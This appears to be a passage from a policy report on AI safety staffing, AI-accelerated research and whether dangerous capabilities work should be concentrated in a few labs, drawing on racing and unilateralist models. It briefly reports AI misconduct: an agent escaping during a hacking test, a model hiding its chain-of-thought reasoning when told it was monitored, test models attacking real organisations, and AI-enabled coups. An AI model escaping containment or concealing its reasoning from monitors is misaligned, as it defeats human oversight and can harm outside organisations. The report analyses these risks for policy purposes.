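Excluding salespeople, lawyers and recruiters from the total more than triples the share of staff who work on safety. Excluding security and product-safety staff from the safety count then reverses much of that increase. None of these shares reaches a fifth, the level in the hypothetical staffing rule discussed earlier. For safety staff to make up a fifth of all employees, the four companies would need about 2,200 of them, nearly six times as many as Glass.ai found.

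The worldwide ratio is just as sensitive to who is counted. The 2025 list has about 620 technical staff at organisations that were still active. Comparing them with 100,000 machine-learning researchers gives a ratio of roughly 160 to 1, while comparing them with the assumed 3,000 researchers at four frontier labs gives about 5 to 1. The second comparison better fits the worry that too much talent goes into frontier capabilities research, although it leaves out Meta, the Chinese labs and everyone else near the frontier. A campaigner who quotes 300 to 1 today is using an old count of safety researchers and a very broad count of capabilities researchers.

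Labs also vary widely around the average. The MATS contractor found that xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had practically no safety teams.

### What safety researchers work on

The 2025 list sorts organisations by their main subject, so it shows only roughly how safety researchers divide their work. Of the 645 technical staff in the table, 122 worked in interpretability groups and 100 in groups that evaluate models. By this count, half of the specialist evaluators outside the labs worked for the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), and the rest worked for the Californian non-profit METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

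The categories are crude. All 40 people at Anthropic were classified as interpretability researchers, although Hubinger's team there was building sleeper agents. Evaluation groups study both how models behave and whether they have dangerous capabilities.

Conference papers show a different balance. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts (the last conference of 2026 had not yet taken place). The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The table gives the main subjects, along with two small ones relevant to this report.

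| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

If only the last two rows count as dangerous capability testing, it makes up just 2.6% of the safety papers. Including all the red-teaming papers raises the share to about 15%, which is too high because many red-teamers only look for ways past a model's refusals. A count of conference papers probably understates the amount of testing, because it leaves out work such as the reports METR publishes on its own website.

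Safety research has also become less concentrated in specialist organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist organisations. A few groups still did the specialist testing outside the labs in 2025, so this testing is much more concentrated than safety research as a whole.

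Fellowships give an early indication of what new researchers will work on. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 post by Garg, labels the projects and mentors from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) with their research themes. Garg describes a fellowship project as a bet on where the field should train its next researchers. The project lists don't give the number of researchers, because one mentor may take several fellows and another none, and some fellows will leave the field or join a capabilities team.

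Training more fellows does not automatically produce more researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. As a result, these organisations hire very selectively, and promising candidates cannot get in. MATS found that AI was making this worse, because automation raises the standard newcomers have to meet.

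### When AI does part of the research

A head count is less useful now that it isn't safe to assume one researcher's output is roughly comparable with another's, or with the same person's output a year earlier. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, with the engineer directing and reviewing. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

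Surveys suggest a smaller gain. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it actually helps.

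In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make this estimate. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the figure does not mean that Claude has replaced a quarter of the researchers.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report in November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between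 March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. On that rough arithmetic, AI is worth as much as expanding the rest of the research effort by two-thirds, and a count of employees would not include that contribution.

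Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, 100 researchers would be doing the work of 1,200. But the measured pace had only doubled, so either the employees were overestimating or faster individual work does not translate directly into better models. METR heard that AI mostly helped people do research and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, so for now it is more accurate to treat AI as increasing each employee's output than to count agents as extra employees.

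Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is fair, but the redactions mean that the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement.

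There is some disagreement about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

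For the balance between safety and capabilities, the important question is which side AI helps more. Suppose a lab has n_s safety researchers and n_c capabilities researchers, and AI multiplies their output by a_s and a_c. The safety share of the lab's effective research effort is then

a_s n_s / (a_s n_s + a_c n_c)

In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, safety has 10% of the staff. If AI doubles the output of the capabilities researchers but raises that of the safety researchers by only a fifth, safety's effective share falls to about 6%. If AI instead doubles safety output and raises capabilities output by a fifth, the share rises to about 16%. METR's estimate concerns capabilities, and AI's effect on safety researchers' output may be quite different. Chen and colleagues' tests of agents suggest that this effect can be large, at least for failures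 that researchers already know how to measure.

### Targets for computing power and money

OpenAI's best-known safety target was a share of computing power, which accounts for the work of AI agents better than a head count does. In 2023 the company formed a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised 20% of its computing power to the team's work. Mint reports that within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

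Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share would have shrunk, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. If total capacity then grew tenfold (an assumed figure), 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one. To preserve a balance, a pledge would have to cover all the computing power a lab uses each year, including what its research agents use.

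Later in 2023 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is more demanding than OpenAI's pledge, but the two are hard to compare. A budget includes salaries as well as computing power, and "ethical use" could include a lot of product work that Superalignment would not have done. A lab could meet this target and still have a small alignment team.

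Measuring money also leaves the problem of how to classify the work. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $3 billion in two years and has an estimated 50 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. That is $60 million per employee, so the company would make up a much larger share of a budget count than of a head count. Whether it belongs under safety or frontier capabilities depends on what its employees work on, and its only public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants.

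An outside assessor with enough access could settle such cases. When METR assessed Anthropic, it used the company's headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents and records of which employees had contributed to progress. So at least one frontier lab already has most of the figures that Glass.ai had to estimate from LinkedIn, and has shown them to an outside organization.

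## Arguments for keeping the work in a few labs

There are four main arguments for keeping dangerous capabilities research in a few labs. Every extra site is another place where an accident can happen, and every independent lab is another party that might misjudge a risk. Labs that compete may cut corners on safety, and a larger research effort may bring dangerous systems sooner.

The arguments support different kinds of concentration. The risk of accidents depends on how many sites there are and what work is done there. The risk of misjudgement depends on how many organisations can act alone, and the risk of racing depends on how many compete. The pace of research depends on how many people and computers are doing it. A policy that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

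### Accidents

Suppose that every lab doing hazardous work has the same small chance p of a serious accident each year, and that accidents at different labs are independent. One lab gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p, and N labs all get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If p is 0.5% (an assumed figure) and T is ten years, the chance of at least one accident is about 14% with three labs and 78% with 30. This is true even if no lab is careless. Each of the 30 has only a 5% chance of an accident over the decade, which its managers could honestly consider low. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) make a similar point about virus research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They think even a moderate-sized programme would put many lives at risk.

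The argument also relies on a premise missing from the formula, that closing a lab removes its risk. If 27 of the 30 labs close and their staff stop doing this work, there will be fewer accidents, but only because there is less research. If the staff continue the work at the three remaining labs, the number of accidents depends on what causes them. The table compares 30 labs of ten people with three labs of 100 over ten years, with the yearly risk for a lab of ten fixed at 0.5%.

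| What a lab's yearly risk depends on | 30 labs of 10 people | 3 labs of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Only on being a separate site | 78% | 14% |
| The square root of its staff | 78% | 38% |
| The number of its staff | 78% | 78% |

If accidents come from individual mistakes, moving everyone into three buildings does not alone make accidents less likely. Supporters of concentration can reply that a large site can afford guards, safety specialists and well-rehearsed procedures, so each researcher there is less likely to cause an accident. That is plausible, but halving each person's risk would only reduce the 78% to 53%, and matching the 14% would take a tenfold reduction.

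Accident data exist for virus labs. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk of experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily among mammals. US high-containment labs recorded four accidental infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per lab each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, estimated from various models at between 5% and 60%, to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year. They put the death toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion, although their inputs for the lower figure (24% of 7 billion people infected, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million.

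They also calculated the risk per worker. Labs run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year, which is higher than the first estimate for an entire lab. For a lab with five full-time workers, the per-worker rate implies an infection risk of about 5% a year, compared with 0.2% using the per-lab rate. Part of the gap may arise because the 0.2% figure counts infections at only one safety level but labs at several. The data are too inconsistent to show whether risk depends on the number of labs or the number of workers.

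Ron Fouchier, who runs experiments of this kind in Rotterdam, disputed the estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015. He objected that historical averages don't reflect the precautions in his lab. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he started from a risk below 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He divided that by ten to account for sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He also lowered the estimated chance of onward spread by a factor of thousands, mostly because of treatment and quarantine. By his calculation, an infection would spread beyond his lab less than once in 33 billion years.

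Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of ten "arbitrary". Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year. Their best point is that sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers do not protect other labs when staff send out dangerous material believing it is harmless, as happened in three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

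Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger argument, since Fouchier multiplied many guesses together and assumed that safeguards fail independently. But their own range is not necessarily reliable. Ten labs at the rates they proposed would have a yearly risk of 0.1% to 1%, whereas a later assessment by Gryphon Scientific, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the yearly risk of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%.

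Even small risks add up across labs. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 14 labs working on modified bird flu had a 15.8% chance of releasing a virus within five years. (They give the yearly rate as 0.3% per lab, which would make the five-year risk 19%, so the rate is probably rounded.) Their own simulations suggest routine testing as an alternative to closing labs. When one worker caught a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19, it infected at least 50 people in 42% of runs without routine testing. Weekly tests of lab workers cut this to between 20% and 30%, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers isolated, so at best they would reduce the risk about as much as closing half the labs.

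Nobody has accident records of this kind for AI, so any value of p is a guess. The type of hazard gives some idea of which row of the table applies. The risk of someone stealing a model's weights depends mostly on how many sites hold a copy, because each site needs its own protection. The risk of an agent escaping during a hacking test, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, depends more on the number of tests. Three labs that ran as many tests as 30 would give agents just as many chances to escape. The accident argument is therefore a good reason to limit copies of the most dangerous models, but a weak reason to limit the number of organisations that test them.

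### Misjudgement

A lab can also cause harm by misjudging the consequences of something it does on purpose. For example, it might publish a dangerous method because it wrongly expects defenders to benefit more than attackers. Such mistakes become more likely as more parties are able to act alone, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

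"The Unilateralist's Curse" models a group of N parties who all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value V, which nobody knows, and each party estimates it with an independent random error that averages zero. A party acts if its own estimate is above zero, and one party is enough to bring the action about. The action therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and in a larger group the highest estimate is usually further above the true value.

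Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of N parties acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 40% for three parties and 82% for ten, even though no party is selfish, reckless or systematically optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland and could not be recalled. An AI model's weights cannot be recalled either once anyone can download them. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it after a mistake, which makes the unilateralist's curse milder.

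By the same arithmetic, a worthwhile action is more likely to be wrongly blocked when more parties can block it. Suppose that a pause in frontier research would be worthwhile (V = +1) but would work only if every lab took part. The chance that at least one lab wrongly refuses is 40% with three labs and 82% with ten. People who want the option of slowing down therefore have a reason to prefer few labs, even if they trust all of them equally.

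The main objection to concentrating decisions is that a single lab's mistakes go unchecked. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the unilateralist's curse, but gives no protection if the tallest person is biased or mistaken. A lab with a monopoly has the same weakness, and also a financial interest in going ahead. If commercial pressure made a single lab overestimate the action's value by 1, it would act 50% of the time, compared with a 40% chance that at least one of three unbiased labs would act. But if competition puts the same pressure on all three, that chance rises to 88%.

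It is better to have several parties judge and to bind them all to the result. If three labs vote and accept the majority's decision, they take the harmful action only 7% of the time, and with nine labs this falls below 1%. Labs that are dangerous when each acts alone therefore make fewer mistakes together than one lab would. Bostrom and colleagues found that majority voting in their model came close to what parties with perfect knowledge would achieve.

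People who cannot take an action can still vote on whether it should be taken. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those who can act may be skewed, since some people chose not to develop the ability because they thought it would do harm. In AI, a panel of only frontier labs would leave out researchers who had declined to build frontier models. A few labs could hold the dangerous models while a much larger group judged what to do with them. This would keep most of the benefit of concentration and answer much of the objection about skewed votes.

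If the parties cannot vote, each can still demand stronger evidence before it acts. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely, four parties do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. In the example where V is −1, this reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. But if one of the four acts on any positive estimate, the chance rises to about 21%. The benefit of voluntary caution therefore depends heavily on the least cautious lab. The parties in the model also act purely for the common good, which commercial labs do not.

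Some critics doubt that the curse needs a remedy. Many scientific and political advances began with someone who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The second explanation fits AI companies poorly, since they reward people for being first.

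Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory of the curse but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because years of later tests exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. He also thinks large technology companies should worry about it more than small ones, because they can release a harmful product to vast numbers of people before any regulator reacts. Having fewer labs would therefore make the judgement of the remaining ones much more important.

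### Racing

Labs that judge the risks correctly may still take them to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assume that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything, that safety precautions slow a team down, and that the winning team's precautions determine whether there is a disaster.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. When μ is large, the outcome depends mostly on capability, but when μ is small, a weak team can win by choosing less safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as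 bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Each victory it takes from a rival in this way is worth e × s to it. The cost is δ less safety in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so e × s/μ = 1/n, which gives

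s = μ/(n × e)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Every additional team reduces safety because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by taking risks.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weak teams take greater risks to compensate. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, because at any higher level the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

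| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The table shows that, in the model, more teams make a disaster more likely, and so does more information. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. It is large with two teams and almost disappears with ten.

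Neither finding holds in every setting. When μ is 10, skill matters far more than risk-taking. If teams also know only their own capability, adding a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.7%, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough that it doesn't need to cut corners.

The result about information seems to support Shevlane and colleagues' worry about rivals seeing strong test results. But the model deals with knowledge of capability and assumes that teams cannot make agreements. Labs that wanted to agree on precautions would need to know whether the others were following them. The model therefore gives no reason to keep safety practices secret.

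Reducing the number of labs may also increase the hostility between those that remain. In the case without information, safety depends only on the number of labs multiplied by their enmity, so five labs with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. If a government merged its domestic companies into one national project and a hostile country did the same, there would be fewer labs but probably much more enmity, and the danger could stay the same or increase.

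Supporters of concentration can answer that a merger may create a large lead, which would let the leader take more precautions. This is right when capabilities are public, but it depends on which labs merge or close. If three labs have capabilities of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Closing the weakest lab leaves that chance unchanged, while closing the second-best widens the lead to 0.8 and reduces the chance to 20%. A licence that only large companies could afford would tend to remove the weakest labs, whose closure helps least in this case.

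In the model, a single lab has no reason to cut safety, so the danger disappears completely. That is too optimistic, because the model assumes every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, which leaves out misjudgement. It also leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product and governments that might step in. The model explains well how careful companies can end up taking risks they dislike, but its percentages are not forecasts. It also supports widening the leader's lead and reducing hostility at least as strongly as it supports having fewer labs.

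### Pace

The last argument is that fewer researchers would make slower progress, which would give safety research time to catch up. This holds only if keeping the work in a few labs reduces the number of researchers, that number limits progress, and safety research slows down less than capabilities research.

As an illustration, suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers R multiplied by computing power C:

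output = k√(R × C)

where k is a constant. Halving the researchers multiplies output by √0.5, or 0.71, a cut of about 29%. At that rate, a powerful system that was ten years away would take about 14 years. Safety researchers would gain four years if their own work continued at the old speed, but less if they needed the newest models for their experiments.

The four-year delay also depends on computing power staying constant. If computing power doubled every year, one year's growth would make up for the loss of half the researchers. Based on total output over the whole period, a system that was ten years away would arrive only about one year late.

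The square root is itself a guess. It gives researchers and computing power equal weight, but a lab may have many more ideas than it has computers to test them on. If output depended on R^0.2 × C^0.8, a limit that halved the number of researchers would cut output by 13%, while one that halved computing power would cut it by 43%.

Labs can also replace the people they lose, so persuading researchers to leave has much less effect when many qualified applicants are waiting. If half the researchers left and the lab filled four-fifths of the vacancies with equally good people, its staff would be 90% of its original size and it would lose only about 5% of its output. A lasting reduction in output would require a cap on positions or a shortage of people who can do the work.

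How much a cap on staff reduces research output depends on whether AI assists researchers or works independently. If AI doubles what each person can do, halving the staff still cuts output by 29%. If AI agents work independently and already contribute as much as all the human researchers, halving the staff removes only a quarter of the total research effort, and output falls by 13%. METR's findings at Anthropic are closer to the first case, but a cap will become less effective if agents do more of the work alone.

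A more basic problem is that concentration may speed up research. If ten equal labs each have a tenth of the researchers and computing power, the formula implies that each produces a tenth of what a single merged lab would. If the ten keep their work secret and all make the same discoveries, merging them would make the field advance ten times as fast. To return to the old pace without reducing its computing power, the merged lab would have to dismiss 99% of its researchers. This is an extreme case, since real labs pursue different ideas and learn from one another's publications and former employees. But labs surely duplicate some work, and every merger would speed up progress by removing part of that duplication.

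Supporters of concentration could reply that a single lab, unlike ten competing ones, can choose to go slowly without a rival overtaking it. This is probably the best form of the argument, but a monopoly would still have to choose to slow down. One that wanted the profits or the military advantage sooner could use its combined staff and computers to go faster. Anyone who wants concentration to slow progress would also need to limit the lab's computing power or give someone outside it the authority to hold it back.

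## Arguments for spreading the work more widely

People who want to spread dangerous capabilities research more widely often start by arguing that an outside authority can't restrain a lab without understanding what it is doing, and that most of the people and equipment needed for that are inside the labs. They also worry that a few similar labs will overlook the same dangers, and that anyone with sole control of the strongest systems will have too much power. Some suspect that the labs' safety proposals are partly a way to keep out competitors. Others doubt that any lab can keep a dangerous ability to itself for more than a few months.

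### Checking the labs' findings

Unlike a chemist who doubts a published result, someone who doubts a lab's claim about its newest model usually cannot repeat the experiment, because only the lab has the model, the training data and enough computing power.

Universities lost ground to industry well before ChatGPT. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. These figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* explains that companies had come to dominate the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research needs. Many academics had given up lines of research because they could not compete, according to Ahmed in Slashdot's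 *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*.

Industry still dominates, with more than 90% of notable new models according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure covers a broader set of models than the 2021 figure, which covers only the ten largest, so the two don't show that industry's share has fallen. The nearest recent figures for PhDs come from CRA, an association of North American computing departments. They cover all of computing, and industry is still the most common destination.

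The labs also disclose less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, frontier labs have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts and increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they reveal, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index.

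People who favour concentration can answer that checking a model doesn't require building a rival to it. A lab could give a few trusted assessors access and keep its training methods secret, since publishing them would help everyone else go faster. That would deal with many doubts about specific claims. But the labs choose whom to invite, and the assessors check only what they and the lab think of checking. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic also show that assessors can see evidence they can't show anyone else.

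In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski calls for many more people to be involved. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Aviation is an awkward example, since very few companies build large airliners. Investigators, airlines and regulators in many countries examine accidents without needing to build aircraft. The comparison therefore supports spreading scrutiny much more clearly than spreading production.

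Konwinski proposes a "research commons", in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing power and access to leading models. He concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Konwinski hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. A model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B offers some support for this. Stanford HAI reports that it matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers selected its training data more carefully.

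However, such work is frontier capabilities research, and a commons that succeeded at it would intensify the race between developers and speed up AI progress. A commons limited to testing and alignment research would avoid much of that, although some of its findings would still help advance capabilities. Konwinski would probably reject this limit, because he wants researchers to be able to work at the frontier.

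### Safety research that stays inside

Outsiders also miss some of the safety research that labs have already done. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company left most of its safety work unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it published most of its work on extreme risks. Both can be true because French-Owen mostly saw work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Gao added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met pushback on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks.

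The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic seems to be more open. Two of its researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other more recently, said staff could generally publish but teams weighed a paper's value against the effort. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the tightening of publication at DeepMind and OpenAI to about 2022, when they began to commercialise their products.

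These anecdotes come from a small number of people, and they are much stronger evidence that labs withhold safety research than of why they do. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most of the withholding probably has mundane causes. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a minor improvement to a known method may not seem worth publishing. Some secrecy is also justified. For example, a lab that finds a reliable way around the safeguards of a model already on sale should not publish the method.

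One worry is "safety hoarding", where a lab keeps a useful safety method secret for commercial advantage. It might want to be the only supplier that cautious customers trust, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it.

The best evidence for such behaviour comes from self-driving cars. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry about why companies were reluctant to share crash data. They found that companies regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive edge. The incentive is probably stronger for cars than for chatbots, because a car company must show that its product is safe before putting it on the road. If regulators imposed a similar condition on AI, companies would be more tempted to hoard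 what they know about safety.

When labs keep their findings to themselves, one lab may release a model with a fault that another already knows how to fix. Teams also repeat each other's work, and outside researchers must guess which problems the labs have covered. They may avoid an obvious topic because they wrongly assume that a lab is working on it. Secrecy might have one benefit, since a lab that cannot copy its rivals would need its own safety team. But a careless lab could choose not to build one, so this benefit does not seem to justify the secrecy.

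Concentration might solve part of this problem, because a single lab has no rivals to hide its safety methods from, and three labs can reach an agreement more easily than 30. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. However, the public description of the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer, and an agreement among four companies does not help researchers elsewhere. An auditor bound to confidentiality could read a lab's unpublished safety research and report whether the lab was holding back anything important for commercial reasons, without requiring it to publish hazardous details.

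### Shared blind spots

Labs that hire similar people, train models in similar ways and sell to the same customers may miss the same problems. For example, they have all found it useful to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can fill this reasoning with irrelevant sentences and still answer a question correctly. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions, it hid much of its thinking, especially when told that someone was monitoring it. If other labs' models develop the same skill, those labs could lose an important safeguard at about the same time.

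A small calculation shows why more labs may not help. Suppose that the labs' common methods cannot detect a proportion b of dangerous flaws, and that each lab independently misses any other flaw with probability q. The chance that all N labs miss a given flaw is

b + (1 − b)q^N

Suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to every lab, and that each lab independently misses 30% of the rest. Three labs together then miss 12.4% of all flaws, and ten labs still miss just over 10%. If one outside group instead joins the original three and uses a different method, which catches half of all flaws, including half of those the labs cannot see, the share that everyone misses falls to 6.2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that whoever finds a flaw tells the others and that they act on it. Still, it suggests that spreading the work helps mainly when it brings in different methods.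 A fourth company with the same training methods and the same customers would add little.

There is some evidence that working at a lab narrows what people study. French-Owen saw people at OpenAI focus much more on misuse and everyday harms than on the danger of AI systems seeking power. One former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution, which would discourage work on problems that nobody can yet solve. Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had been room for research without a commercial use, but that it was probably harder now to stay insulated from commercial pressure.

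None of this measures how much the labs' agendas overlap, or how much they would differ if someone else funded them. Safety research as a whole is fairly diverse, judging by the earlier count of conference papers, so the danger of a shared blind spot is greatest in work only the labs can do, such as research on their unreleased models.

Outsiders can make the same mistakes as the labs. AI systems from several labs have attacked real organisations, as Hindustan Times reports, and so has a frontier model that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. In Anthropic's case, an outside contractor had told the models that they were in a simulation but left them connected to the internet. The similarity of these accidents supports the worry about shared error. But it also supports the case for fewer sites for hazardous tests, because a government institute and a contractor were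 no better than the labs at containing a model. Variety in methods is worth having, but it does not require every group to run its own hacking trials.

### Power over the strongest systems

Seizing a country by force usually requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the ministries running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace the people who might refuse.

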